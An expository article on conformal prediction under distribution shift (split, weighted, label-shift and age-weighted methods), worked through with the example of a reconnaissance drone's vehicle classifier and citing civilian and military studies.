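# Conformal prediction for changing battlefield data: weighted, adaptive and online methods

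## Prediction sets and why battlefield data break their guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of possible answers. The user picks an error rate, say 10%, and the method builds sets that leave out the right answer no more often than that. It works with any model, from a linear regression to a neural network, and assumes very little about the data. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the framework in a 2005 book. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a full modern account of the theory.

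The error rate holds only if new cases resemble the labelled cases used to set the method's cut-off. In war they often don't, because seasons change, fronts move, and an opponent has an incentive to disguise its vehicles.

A small reconnaissance drone might send its camera images to a neural network that labels each vehicle as a tank, truck, civilian car or decoy. For each image, the network outputs four probabilities that sum to one. An operator who reads "tank, 0.55" may not be able to rely on that number, because neural networks often output probabilities that do not match how often they are right. A prediction set instead lists the plausible labels, such as {tank, decoy}, and comes with a rate at which such sets contain the true label.

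### From probabilities to a prediction set

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which divides the labelled data in two. One part trains the network. The other part, the calibration set, only sets a cut-off. Suppose the drone's developers hold back 99 labelled images for calibration. They choose a target miscoverage rate (alpha) of 0.1, meaning that 10% of the sets may omit the true label. They then take the following steps.

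1. Choose a nonconformity score: a number measuring how badly a candidate label fits an image according to the network, with higher meaning worse. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the network gives the label.
2. Compute the score of the true label on each of the 99 calibration images. If the network gave "truck" a probability of 0.7 on an image of a truck, the score is 0.3.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
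4. For a new image, compute the score of all four labels and keep every label whose score does not exceed the cut-off.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.82, a label enters the set when its probability is at least 0.18. An image with probabilities of 0.55 for tank, 0.30 for decoy, 0.10 for truck and 0.05 for civilian car gives the set {tank, decoy}. A clearer image, with 0.93 for tank, gives {tank}.

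In general, with n calibration images, the cut-off is the score at position (1 − alpha)(n + 1), rounded up, in the sorted list. Here that position is 0.9 × 100 = 90. The "+ 1" accounts for the new image, so with fewer than nine calibration images and alpha = 0.1, the position lies beyond the end of the list, and the prediction set must include all four labels to keep the guarantee. At alpha = 0.01, the developers would need all 99 images to get a cut-off, which would be the largest score.

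The coverage guarantee does not ensure that prediction sets are useful. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) examined a skin-lesion classifier and grouped its seven labels into benign and malignant, the distinction a doctor needs. Most of the sets contained labels from both groups. The problem is more serious for the drone. The set {truck, civilian car} may be valid, but it leaves open whether the vehicle is civilian, which an operator must settle before an attack.

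### The rank argument

To prove that this works, we add the new image to the 99 calibration images and score the true label of each, which gives 100 scores. We assume for now that no two scores are equal. If the new image came about in the same way as the other 99, nothing distinguishes it from them, so its score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, with probability 1/100 each.

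If the new score ranks from 1st to 90th, counting from the smallest, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so it cannot exceed the cut-off, which is the 90th smallest calibration score, and the set includes the true label. If it ranks from 91st to 100th, at least 90 calibration scores lie below it, and the set leaves out the true label. The set therefore includes the true label with probability 90/100, and ties can only raise that probability.

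The argument holds however poor the network is. A bad network gives true labels high scores, which raises the cut-off and enlarges the sets, but they still cover at the chosen rate. The argument does require exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the 100 labelled images stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, and so are images picked at random, without replacement, from a single archive. Images in the order a campaign produces them are generally not exchangeable. If the 99 calibration images date from July and the new one from January, moving the snowy January image to the front of the list gives a sequence with a very different probability, and the new score is no longer equally likely to take every rank.

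### What 90% coverage averages over

A set covers if it contains the true label. "90% coverage" can still mean three different things, depending on what the average runs over.

The rank argument gives marginal coverage, which averages over the draws of both the calibration images and the new image. If a thousand separate drone programmes each collected their own 99 calibration images and then classified one new vehicle, about 900 of the thousand prediction sets would contain the true label.

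A commander has only one of those programmes. Training-conditional coverage is the average coverage over new cases, with the 99 calibration images held fixed. It varies from one calibration set to the next. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent draws without ties, it exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − alpha)(n + 1) and alpha(n + 1), which is Beta(90, 10) for the drone. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is about 0.03. Through bad luck in the draw, roughly one calibration set in six leaves the drone with true coverage permanently below 0.87. With 1,000 images, the standard deviation falls to about 0.01. Developers who can't get more images can instead raise the cut-off from the 90th smallest score to the 94th, which reduces the chance that true coverage falls below 0.9 to about 6%.

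This result needs independent draws, whereas marginal coverage needs only exchangeability. Independence is hard to get from drone footage, because 99 frames of the same three trucks are closer to three observations than to 99. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, August 2026) reports the same problem for a search-and-rescue robot that classifies terrain. Its 8,058 simulated test patches came from only 52 images. When the researchers resampled whole images instead of single patches, the error bars on their calibration measurements roughly tripled.

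Long-run coverage is the fraction of the sets actually issued over time that contained the true label, and it involves no probability. If the drone issued 2,000 sets over a campaign and 1,800 contained the true label, long-run coverage was 90%, regardless of how the images arose. An online rule that adjusts the cut-off after each outcome can move this fraction towards its target even when the data keep changing. However, because the fraction is an average over time, all 200 misses could fall in the same fortnight.

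None of the three averages measures coverage for an individual label. Suppose civilian cars make up 5% of the drone's images. Its sets could cover 92% of the other vehicles and only 52% of the civilian cars, and overall coverage would still be 90%. Gaps this large do occur. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (Kasa and Taylor, 2023) tested a plant classifier on a dataset where most species are rare. In one configuration, overall coverage was 0.899, almost exactly the 0.9 target, but 72% of the species fell below 0.9. Some of that is noise from species with only a few images, but noise does not explain why coverage averaged only 0.505 when each species was weighted equally.

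### Three ways the data can change

Covariate shift means that the inputs change in frequency while the chance of each label given the input stays the same. On the battlefield, the usual cause is new terrain or a new season. Suppose 80% of the calibration images show vehicles on open ground and 20% show them along tree lines, and the cut-off gives 95% coverage on the former and 70% on the latter, or 90% overall. The unit then moves into forest and the proportions flip. Coverage on each kind of image is unchanged, but overall coverage falls to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%. The old cut-off is too low for the new mix because most of the calibration scores came from easy images. Weighting each calibration image by how common its kind has become can correct the cut-off, provided the calibration set contains some tree-line images.

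Under label shift, the mix of vehicles changes but each type looks the same as before, as when a front line full of armour gives way to a road full of evacuees. With the coverage rates above, 52% for civilian cars and 92% for the rest, overall coverage falls from 90% to 76% when the share of cars rises from 5% to 40%, and the extra misses are all on civilian cars.

The hardest change to handle is one in the probability of a label given the image. If the enemy starts to field inflatable tanks good enough to fool the camera, an image that showed a real tank nineteen times in twenty last month may show one only half the time this month. Modified vehicles cause a similar problem, such as a tank under an improvised metal shell that makes it look like a truck. Unlabeled images can't reveal this kind of change, since they may look exactly as they did before. Reweighting by image type doesn't correct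 for it either, because the label probabilities have changed within a type.

Real campaigns mix all three. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon data showing that about 60% of object identifications by Maven, the US military's targeting platform, are correct overall, against 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate drops below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures measure the accuracy of single guesses, not coverage, but they suggest how far a model's scores might move between a clear day and a foggy one.

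### Two military cases

The best-known example of a military recogniser failing after a change of data dates from 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first looked for a single surface-to-surface missile using a sensor with an oblique view. The Air Force then switched to a sensor with a nearly overhead view, and the program had to find several missiles. Its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", while its own confidence was 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. He gave these round numbers in a talk, without saying how many images were tested, so they are best read as rough estimates.

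The program had no conformal layer. Suppose its developers had added one and calibrated it on the oblique images, where the program performed well. True labels would have had low scores on those images, so the cut-off would have been low. On the overhead images, whenever the program gave a wrong label a probability of 0.9, the right label could have had a probability of at most 0.1, and therefore a score of at least 0.9. Most sets would have held a single wrong label, and coverage could have fallen to about 25%. The operator would have seen small sets that looked decisive on both kinds of image. Reweighting would probably not have helped if the oblique images included nothing like the view from overhead.

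Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has tried conformal methods on military-style imagery. Copley, Finlay and Hiett (2024) presented the trials in *Application of Conformal Prediction to Aerial and Satellite Images* in September 2024, a month after UK Space Command launched Tyche, a 150 kg surveillance satellite that processes images in orbit and has limited bandwidth. They used Vision-1 satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 metres and a public set of drone images of floating objects. They trained a separate copy of YOLOv5 nano, an object detector small enough for a light satellite, on each set.

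A detector has to find objects as well as name them, so the team used conformal risk control, a generalisation that can bound the average of losses other than miscoverage. One loss they chose was the false negative rate, the share of real objects that the detector misses. They tested alpha at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on the satellite images and at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the drone images. These targets are loose, since a false negative rate of 0.3 allows the detector to miss three in ten real objects on average. The team probably chose them because both models gave some real objects scores close to zero, and a threshold low enough to catch those objects would also let through many false detections. The team also applied the method to the boxes that the detector draws around objects, with alpha at 0.2 on the satellite images. Many boxes barely changed in size, but a poor predictor could make them much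 larger.

Copley and colleagues concluded that conformal methods can pick detector settings that guarantee low error rates, and could form part of the checks before a model enters operational use. They listed monitoring satellite data for drift, to prompt retraining, as future work. The trials therefore show that the method runs on small military-style detectors, but not what happens once the imagery changes.

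Scarce data makes the problem worse. Defense One noted that the armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, and that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR* (Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio, 2024) builds prediction sets for targets in radar images with only a small amount of measured data for training and calibration. By the Beta formula above, true coverage can vary widely when the calibration set is small, even if the data don't change.

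### Coverage lost in measurement

Controlled measurements of lost coverage come mostly from civilian data. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to spot tumours in tissue images from three clinics and calibrated them on 1,000 images. Coverage met its target on new images from the same clinics but fell short on images from two others. The networks' 97.6% accuracy on images from the original clinics did not prevent this. Coverage also missed its target when the researchers kept the original clinics and changed only the proportions of the labels. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored coverage.

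Even a very small change in the data can break the guarantee. Kasa and Taylor calibrated image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labels, and tested them on ImageNet-V2, whose makers had followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could. With a target of 0.99, coverage fell from 0.99 to 0.97, so the miss rate roughly tripled. The average set grew from 32 labels to 51 on the harder images, but this was not enough to keep coverage at the target. With a target of 0.90, coverage fell short on every altered dataset they tried, including drawings, blurred images and photographs chosen to fool a classifier. Coverage fell least for larger networks.

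A change of domain lowers coverage when the scores of true labels rise, but they do not always rise. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of data from the COVID-19 period, found that scores rose sharply on the worst-affected tasks. The largest gap between the old and new cumulative score distributions on those tasks was between 0.68 and 0.96, out of a possible 1. Coverage did not fall when Argüello Ron and colleagues moved their terrain classifier from simulation to a physical arena. Plain split conformal prediction covered 100% of patches in both settings, but its sets were useless because they always listed all five possible classes. This happened because 87% of the calibration scores were almost exactly at the maximum. A variant that first softens the network's probabilities, with a target of 0.90, covered 0.862 of the simulated patches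 and 0.930 of the real ones. It missed its target in simulation rather than in the arena, which suggests that even the direction of a coverage error is hard to predict from a domain change alone.

Fresh labelled images from the new setting solved the problem for the hospitals, but they are the remedy a fighting force is least likely to have in time. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) studies calibration on one sensor and deployment on another, without labels from the new one. It proves that if a method must guarantee coverage of 1 − alpha for every possible relation between the new inputs and their labels, then in the worst case its sets must contain, on average, at least a fraction 1 − alpha of all the labels. For the drone, that is 3.6 labels out of four. A rule that ignores the image does equally well by listing all four labels nine times out of ten and none otherwise. Any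 method that gives smaller sets without new labels has to assume something about how the data changed, and a common assumption is covariate shift.

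## Reweighting old data when only the inputs change

Weighted conformal prediction, introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019), corrects the cut-off for covariate shift without any labels from the new setting. The drone's developers keep their old labelled images but give more weight to the ones that resemble what the drone now sees. To choose the weights, they also need images from the theatre, but these can be unlabelled. This is a large practical advantage, because a reconnaissance drone collects such images on every flight.

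### From weights to a cut-off

The weight of an image is its likelihood ratio, which is the frequency of that kind of input in deployment divided by its frequency in calibration. Suppose the calibration set has 90 images of vehicles on open ground and 10 of vehicles in woods, while images from the theatre are split evenly between the two. Open-ground images then have a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556, and wooded images have a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5.

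Suppose also that the ordinary cut-off misses 5.6% of vehicles in the open and 50% of those in woods. The overall miss rate is then the intended 10% on the calibration mix but 27.8% on the theatre's mix.

The weighted method changes only how the developers compute the cut-off:

1. Give each calibration image its likelihood ratio as a weight, and do the same for the new image.
2. Divide every weight by the total, so that the shares sum to one. With weights w, calibration image i gets the share w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)), where x is the new image.
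3. Place each calibration image's share at its score, and the new image's share at an infinite score.
4. Take as the cut-off the smallest score at which the accumulated share reaches 1 − alpha.

The new image's true label is unknown, so its true score is also unknown, and we set it to infinity, the worst case. If all the weights are equal, every share is 1/(n + 1) and the rule reduces to ordinary split conformal prediction.

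In the example, the calibration weights add up to 90 × 0.556 + 10 × 5 = 100. If the new image is wooded, the total is 105. At alpha = 0.1, the images above the cut-off can have a total weight of at most 10.5. The new image takes up 5 of this, leaving 5.5 for the calibration images. At most one of the ten wooded calibration images can therefore lie above the cut-off, compared with about five under the ordinary cut-off. If the new image shows open ground, 9.5 is left for the calibration images, which is still enough for only one wooded image. The cut-off for the whole theatre therefore depends largely on ten wooded images.

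The infinite score matters more at small alpha. For a wooded test image, its share is 5/105, or 4.8%. At alpha = 0.04, the calibration shares add up to only 95.2%, short of the required 96%, so there is no finite cut-off and the set must contain all four labels. For an open-ground image, the infinite score's share is only 0.6%, and the set can still be informative. With the same mix of terrain, the developers would need 120 calibration images before a wooded image could get a smaller set at alpha = 0.04.

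Unequal weights also reduce the effective size of the calibration set. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the drone this is 100² / 277.8 = 36, so the 100 images act like about 36 equally weighted ones.

### Why the weights restore coverage

The proof adapts the rank argument. Suppose the 100 calibration images and the new one are shuffled together, all with their true labels. Without a shift, each of the 101 is equally likely to be the one from the theatre. With the shift, any given wooded image is nine times as likely as any given open-ground image, since 5/0.556 = 9, and each image's probability equals its share. The new image's score is therefore a random draw from the weighted list of scores, so it lies at or below the weighted cut-off with probability at least 1 − alpha. Moving the new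 image's own share to infinity can only raise the cut-off, so the guarantee still holds.

Tibshirani and colleagues call the underlying property weighted exchangeability. It holds if the joint density of the data is the product of one weight function per data point and a function that does not depend on the order of the points. Ordinary exchangeability is the special case in which every weight function equals one.

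Their theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − alpha if four conditions hold. The calibration cases must be independent draws from one source, and the new case an independent draw from another. The chance of each label given the input must be the same in both sources. Any input that can occur in deployment must also be able to occur in calibration. The developers must know the likelihood ratio, at least up to a constant factor, which cancels when they normalise the weights.

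The guarantee is marginal, so it averages over terrain as well as over calibration sets. Coverage of 98% in the open and 82% in the woods would satisfy it. It also gives no useful upper limit on coverage without further conditions on the weights, because a single heavily weighted image can raise the cut-off a lot.

Developers who need 90% coverage in the woods can compute a separate cut-off from the wooded images alone. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) discusses this approach for stratified samples, in which the collectors draw from each group separately. The covariate-shift theorem does not apply to such samples because the draws are not independent. Separate cut-offs give coverage within each terrain, and therefore for any mix of terrains, without weights. However, each cut-off is based on fewer images. With ten wooded images and alpha = 0.1, the cut-off is the largest of the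 ten scores, and at alpha = 0.04 the set must again contain every label.

### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from NASA airfoils, each with five inputs such as frequency and angle of attack. The prediction sets were intervals for the noise level, with a target coverage of 90%. In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the remaining half. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test cases with probabilities that depended on two of the inputs.

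| Test data | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True likelihood ratio | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated, logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted | Estimated, random forest | 91.0% |

Weighting restored average coverage, but coverage varied more from split to split than it did without a shift. The ordinary method showed almost the same spread on unshifted data when it was given only as many calibration points as the effective sample size, so the smaller effective sample explained the extra variation.

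The experiment's conditions favoured the method. The resampling guaranteed that the chance of each outcome given the inputs stayed the same, and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Five numerical inputs are also far easier to model than a camera image. The result shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold for a drone.

### Estimating the ratio from unlabelled images

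For camera images, the likelihood ratio has no simple formula, so developers usually estimate it with a domain classifier, a second model trained to tell archive images from theatre images. Suppose it trains on 1,000 of each, with the same terrain mixes as before. Of the 600 wooded images, 500 come from the theatre, so a perfect classifier outputs p = 0.833 for a wooded image, and p/(1 − p) is 5. Of the 1,400 open-ground images, 500 come from the theatre, which gives p = 0.357 and a ratio of 0.556. These are the correct weights, and estimating them requires no vehicle labels. The archive images used to train the classifier should come from outside the calibration set, because the main results on estimated weights assume that the training and calibration data are independent.

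Errors in the ratio can lower coverage. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, restate a 2021 bound by Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès on this loss. Under the bound, coverage falls by at most half the mean absolute error of the weights, provided that both the true and the estimated weights average one over the calibration distribution. Suppose the drone's developers believe that 30% of the theatre is wooded when the true share is 50%. Their weights are 0.778 and 3 instead of 0.556 and 5, so the mean absolute error is 0.4 and the guaranteed coverage drops from 90% to 70%. The real loss would usually be smaller. If the resulting cut-off covers 96% of vehicles in the open and 76% in woods, coverage is 90% on the assumed mix and 86% on the true one.

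The bound is loose because many errors in the weights are unrelated to the scores. Pournaderi (2026) proves in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that only the part of the error related to the scores can lower coverage. In one simulation with five inputs, the older bound allowed a poor estimate of the ratio to reduce coverage by 19 percentage points, but the largest loss of coverage it could cause was about 0.3 points.

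A more serious problem arises when p is close to one. The weight is 99 at p = 0.99 and 999 at p = 0.999, so a small error in p changes the weight greatly. In the airfoil experiment, the random forest sometimes gave p = 1 exactly, which makes the weight infinite, so the team had to limit p to between 0.01 and 0.99. The danger is greater with images, because a powerful network might separate the archive from the theatre almost perfectly by haze, image compression or a new lens, even if none of these affects which vehicle is present. If it gave every archive image p = 0.01 and every theatre image p = 0.99, the infinite score would get 99% of the mass, and every prediction set would list all four labels.

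A domain classifier that is better overall can give worse results. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Meghrazi and Li, 2026) fixes the size of the prediction set in advance and estimates how often the set will miss the true label. The estimate is usually the weighted share of calibration images that a set of that size misses, so errors in the weights affect it only if they change that share. In one experiment, recalibrating the domain classifier reduced the average squared error of the weights but made the estimated miss rate less accurate.

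Meghrazi and Li propose estimating the ratio from the model's sorted label scores, which for the drone would be four numbers per image. On photographs with artificial blur, noise and similar damage, this gave better estimates of the miss rate than weights based on the network's internal representation. The estimates still tended to be too low. If a network stays confident on damaged images, it gives them the same scores as clear ones but is wrong more often, and weights based on scores cannot correct for that. Fog could cause the same problem for the drone.

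### Decoys and new sensors

Decoys break the assumption that the chance of each label given the image stays the same, and the change cannot be detected from unlabelled images. Suppose 20% of the theatre's images look so clearly like tanks that the prediction set is {tank}. If 5% of the vehicles in these images used to be decoys and half are now, misses from this group rise from 1% to 10% of all images. Coverage falls from 90% to 81%, while the domain classifier gives the same weights as before.

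The premise can also fail because the developers describe the inputs too coarsely. A weight of 5 for "wooded" is right only if woods in the archive look like woods in the theatre. If the archive shows summer foliage and the theatre has bare winter trees, the terrain weights correct the proportion of wooded images but not the difference in how the woods look. Finer groups would help, as long as the archive contains some winter woods.

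A new sensor violates the assumption that every kind of deployment input can occur in calibration. If the archive has no thermal images, the likelihood ratio for a thermal image is infinite, and no reweighting of daylight images can fix this. When the inputs fall into known groups, Bhattacharyya and Barber handle the problem cautiously by dividing each group's share of the deployment data equally among its calibration cases and assigning the share of any absent group to an infinite score. If 5% of the theatre's images are thermal, they use up half of a 10% error allowance before any daylight image is counted. If more than 10% are thermal, every prediction set must include all the labels, even for daylight images.

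Another option is to make no prediction on unfamiliar inputs. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) replaces the domain classifier with kernel mean matching. This method picks weights, each below a fixed limit, so that the weighted calibration inputs match the deployment inputs on average across many features. A selective version also drops deployment inputs that have no close counterparts in the calibration set, so its coverage result applies only to the inputs that remain. In tests on predicting molecular properties, the matching method cut the gap between actual and target coverage by more than half compared with existing approaches. For the drone, the selective version might send thermal images to a human analyst without a prediction set.

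Their bound on the coverage error is too loose to be useful at the drone's sample size. One part of the bound accounts for the remaining mismatch, and the other shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size. With an effective sample of 36 and 95% confidence, the second part alone is above 100 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take an effective sample of about 15,500.

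### Coverage with the calibration set in hand

Even with the correct weights, training-conditional coverage, meaning the coverage achieved with a particular calibration set, can fall short of the target. In *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, Pournaderi and Xiang (2024) showed that weighting makes this coverage vary more from one calibration set to the next. Their bound on the variation contains an unknown constant, so developers cannot use it to compute a safety margin.

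Pournaderi's 2026 paper removes the constant. In its simulations with 2,000 calibration points and a target of 95%, the standard weighted cut-off gave true coverage below the target for 48% to 53% of calibration sets. This is expected from a method designed to meet the target on average, and it also happens without a shift.

The remedy is to aim higher. Suppose the developers know the likelihood ratio, its largest value is B, and they have m calibration images. If they run the method at a coverage level of 1 − alpha + gamma instead of 1 − alpha, the probability that true miscoverage exceeds alpha is at most

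exp(−m·gamma² / (2B·alpha(1 − alpha) + 3B·gamma)).

In the proof, a cut-off that is too low lies below a fixed point in the theatre's score distribution. This can only happen if the calibration images below that point have at least gamma more weight than expected. The excess is an average of independent, bounded terms, so a standard inequality limits the probability that it is far from its mean.

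For the drone, B is 5. If the method aims for 95% coverage and the risk of falling below 90% must be at most 5%, the formula requires about 1,980 calibration images, of which about 200 would show woods. A sharper version of the bound lowers the total to about 1,170. With only 100 images, no margin is large enough, and the method can guarantee 90% coverage only by listing all four labels every time.

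These numbers partly reflect cautious inequalities, but some of the added variation in coverage is unavoidable. By Pournaderi's formula for large samples, the standard deviation of the drone's true coverage is roughly 0.05 if misses are equally common in both terrains and 0.065 if they all occur in woods, compared with 0.03 without weights. The paper also proves that no rule that sets a single cut-off from the calibration data can avoid variation on the scale set by the effective sample size, which is 36 here.

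The safety margin also makes the prediction sets larger. On four public datasets with artificial shifts, whose largest ratios ranged from 7 to 58, the plain weighted method fell short of the target coverage for about half of the calibration sets. The best version of the margin reduced this to 0.1% or less but widened the intervals by 9% to 78%.

Park and colleagues use a simpler method, which discards calibration images at random to correct the mix. Each image is kept with a probability equal to its weight divided by B. For the drone, this keeps all ten wooded images and on average ten of the 90 open-ground ones, and ordinary methods then apply to the remaining 20 or so. In Pournaderi's tests, this method gave narrower intervals when the shift was mild. It usually did worse when a rare group had the largest weights, unless the developers first capped them. Because the selection is random,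 two analysts with the same images can also get different prediction sets.

### Clipping large weights

Clipping replaces every weight above some limit with the limit. This makes the cut-off more stable, but the weighted calibration set no longer matches the theatre exactly. Clipping is worthwhile when the large weights belong to a rare kind of input. In Pournaderi's main example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and 1% of the deployment data, so its weight is about 21. Clipping at 1 reduces the largest weight to about 1 and shifts the mix by only about one percentage point, which the developers can offset by aiming for 4% miscoverage instead of 5%. Less clipping is better with more data. For the weighted method, the best limit was 5 with 2,000 calibration points and 10 with 5,000, and with 20,000 it was best not to clip at all.

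Clipping fails for the drone because woods are not rare. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, measure the bias from clipping as one minus the average clipped weight and raise the target coverage by that amount. Developers can estimate this average from unlabelled images. If the drone's developers clip the wooded weight from 5 to 4, the average weight is 0.9 × 0.556 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9 and the bias is 0.1. The target rises from 90% to 100%, so every set must contain all the labels.

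Wang and Goel's method also handles the realistic case where developers have to learn the ratio. It applies the limit while fitting the ratio rather than afterwards, so a few unusual images don't distort the fit. If the family of ratios used for fitting includes the true ratio and the samples are large enough, coverage reaches the target for most calibration sets, however large the true ratio gets.

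They tested it on photographs from wildlife cameras, which are closer to drone footage than airfoil measurements are. The task was to identify 182 species in photographs from locations that the training data did not include. In each of 30 trials, they drew 20 old and 20 new locations and used only unlabelled photographs from the new ones to fit the weights. On average, ordinary split conformal prediction fell well short of the 80% coverage target, while the weighted methods came close to it. Coverage varied least with clipped weights, but it was clearly too low at clipping limits of 40 and 80. The mix of species probably differed between locations too, so covariate shift is at best an approximation here. The result is encouraging for the drone, although the test did not include deliberate disguise.

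### When the mix of vehicles changes

Under label shift, the weights depend on the label instead of the image. If civilian cars rise from 5% to 40% of vehicles, each calibration image of a car gets a weight of 0.40/0.05 = 8, and every other image gets 0.60/0.95 = 0.63. The label of the new image is unknown, so the method tests each candidate label with its own weight and cut-off. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this gives coverage of at least 1 − alpha if the developers know the ratio of new to old label frequencies.

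With 100 calibration images, five of them cars, the infinite score gets 7.4% of the probability mass when the candidate is a civilian car and 0.6% when it is a tank. Because 7.4% exceeds alpha = 0.05, every prediction set must include "civilian car". This makes the sets less precise, but it is the safer error when the road is full of evacuees.

This method doesn't need labelled theatre images either. Developers can estimate the new proportions from how often the network outputs each label in the theatre and how often it confuses the labels on old data. The estimate fails if camouflage changes how a type of vehicle looks. Separate cut-offs for each label don't need these proportions, but they require enough calibration images of every type.

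If terrain, vehicle mix and decoys change together, the likelihood ratio generally depends on both the image and its label. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that weighting still works if the developers know this joint ratio, but developers generally cannot estimate it from unlabelled images.

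## Coverage when the size of the change is bounded

Developers who cannot estimate a likelihood ratio can instead assume that the total change is small, whatever its kind. They can then work out how much it could reduce coverage, or raise the cut-off enough to compensate.

The most common measure of the size of a change is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. It also equals the smallest share of cases you would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. In the earlier example, decoys rose from 5% to 50% of the vehicles in the 20% of images that look clearly like tanks. The total variation distance between the old and new labelled images is then 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09, while the distance between the images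 without their labels is zero.

### The coverage-gap bound

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. Analysts give higher weights to cases they expect to resemble the new one, such as recent cases. The new case has a weight of 1, and the cut-off is again a weighted quantile, with the new case's share of the total weight placed at an infinite score. Unlike likelihood ratios, these weights do not depend on the images.

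The theorem makes no assumption about the data:

coverage ≥ 1 − alpha − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the full list of n + 1 scores and its distribution after calibration image i and the new image trade places. If nothing has changed, every dᵢ is zero and coverage is at least 1 − alpha, whatever the weights. If the images are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions that produced the two images, because a swap alters two places in the list.

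The proof modifies the rank argument:

1. Call a score strange if it exceeds the weighted cut-off for all n + 1 scores, including the new one. Strange scores never hold more than a share alpha of the total weight.
2. Pick one of the n + 1 positions at random, with probability equal to its share of the weight, and swap the new score into it.
3. Whenever the prediction set misses the true label, the picked position now holds a strange score. This step requires that no calibration weight exceeds the new image's weight of 1.
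4. If swaps did not affect the distribution, the picked position would hold a strange score with probability at most alpha, by step 1. A swap with image i can raise that probability by at most dᵢ, and averaging over the random pick gives the bound.

The distances are between scores rather than images, which helps a lot with camera data. A classifier might use snow to distinguish January images from July ones almost perfectly, so the distance between the two sets of images would be close to 1. But if snow has little effect on the vehicle network's output, the scores and the coverage hardly change.

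### Weights that shrink with age

Suppose the drone's developers receive a stream of labelled images and multiply each label's weight by 0.99 whenever a new label arrives. After many labels, the weights, including the new image's, sum to about 100.

Under slow drift, the distribution might move by a total variation distance of at most 0.0002 per label, or 0.02 per 100 labels. The weighted average age of the data is about 100 labels, so the weighted average distance from the present distribution is at most 0.02. The swap doubles this, so coverage falls at most four percentage points below a 90% target and stays above 86%. In general, if the drift per label is at most ε and the weights shrink by a factor ρ per label, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ).

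After a sudden change 100 labels ago, up to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the weight is still on older data. If the old and new data have nothing in common, coverage could fall by 37 points. A partial change causes a smaller loss. With the decoys above, the distance is 0.09, so each swap contributes at most 2 × 0.09 − 0.09² = 0.17 to the loss before weighting, and the total loss is at most about six points.

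A smaller ρ discounts older labels faster, which lowers both bounds but also reduces the effective sample size. The table uses the effective sample size for a long history, (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

| Factor per label | Effective labels | Largest loss, slow drift | Largest loss, total change 100 labels ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 399 | 8 points | 61 points |
| 0.99 | 199 | 4 points | 37 points |
| 0.98 | 99 | 2 points | 13 points |
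| 0.95 | 39 | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |

A factor of 0.95 has the best values in the last two columns, but it leaves only 39 effective labels, so true coverage has a standard deviation of about five points, compared with two at 0.99. At a factor of 0.9, the infinite score holds more than 10% of the weight for any finite history, so at alpha = 0.1 every prediction set must list all four labels.

Age is measured here in labels rather than days. A unit that confirms two vehicles a week needs almost a year to collect 100 labels, so the distribution may change much more between consecutive labels than it would if labels arrived faster. No factor helps right after a sudden change, because all the labels predate it.

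The weights must also be fixed in advance. If an analyst throws out the older labels after seeing a run of misses, the weights depend on the data and the simple bound no longer applies. Barber and colleagues give a bound for this case, but it uses distances conditional on the weights, which are harder to judge.

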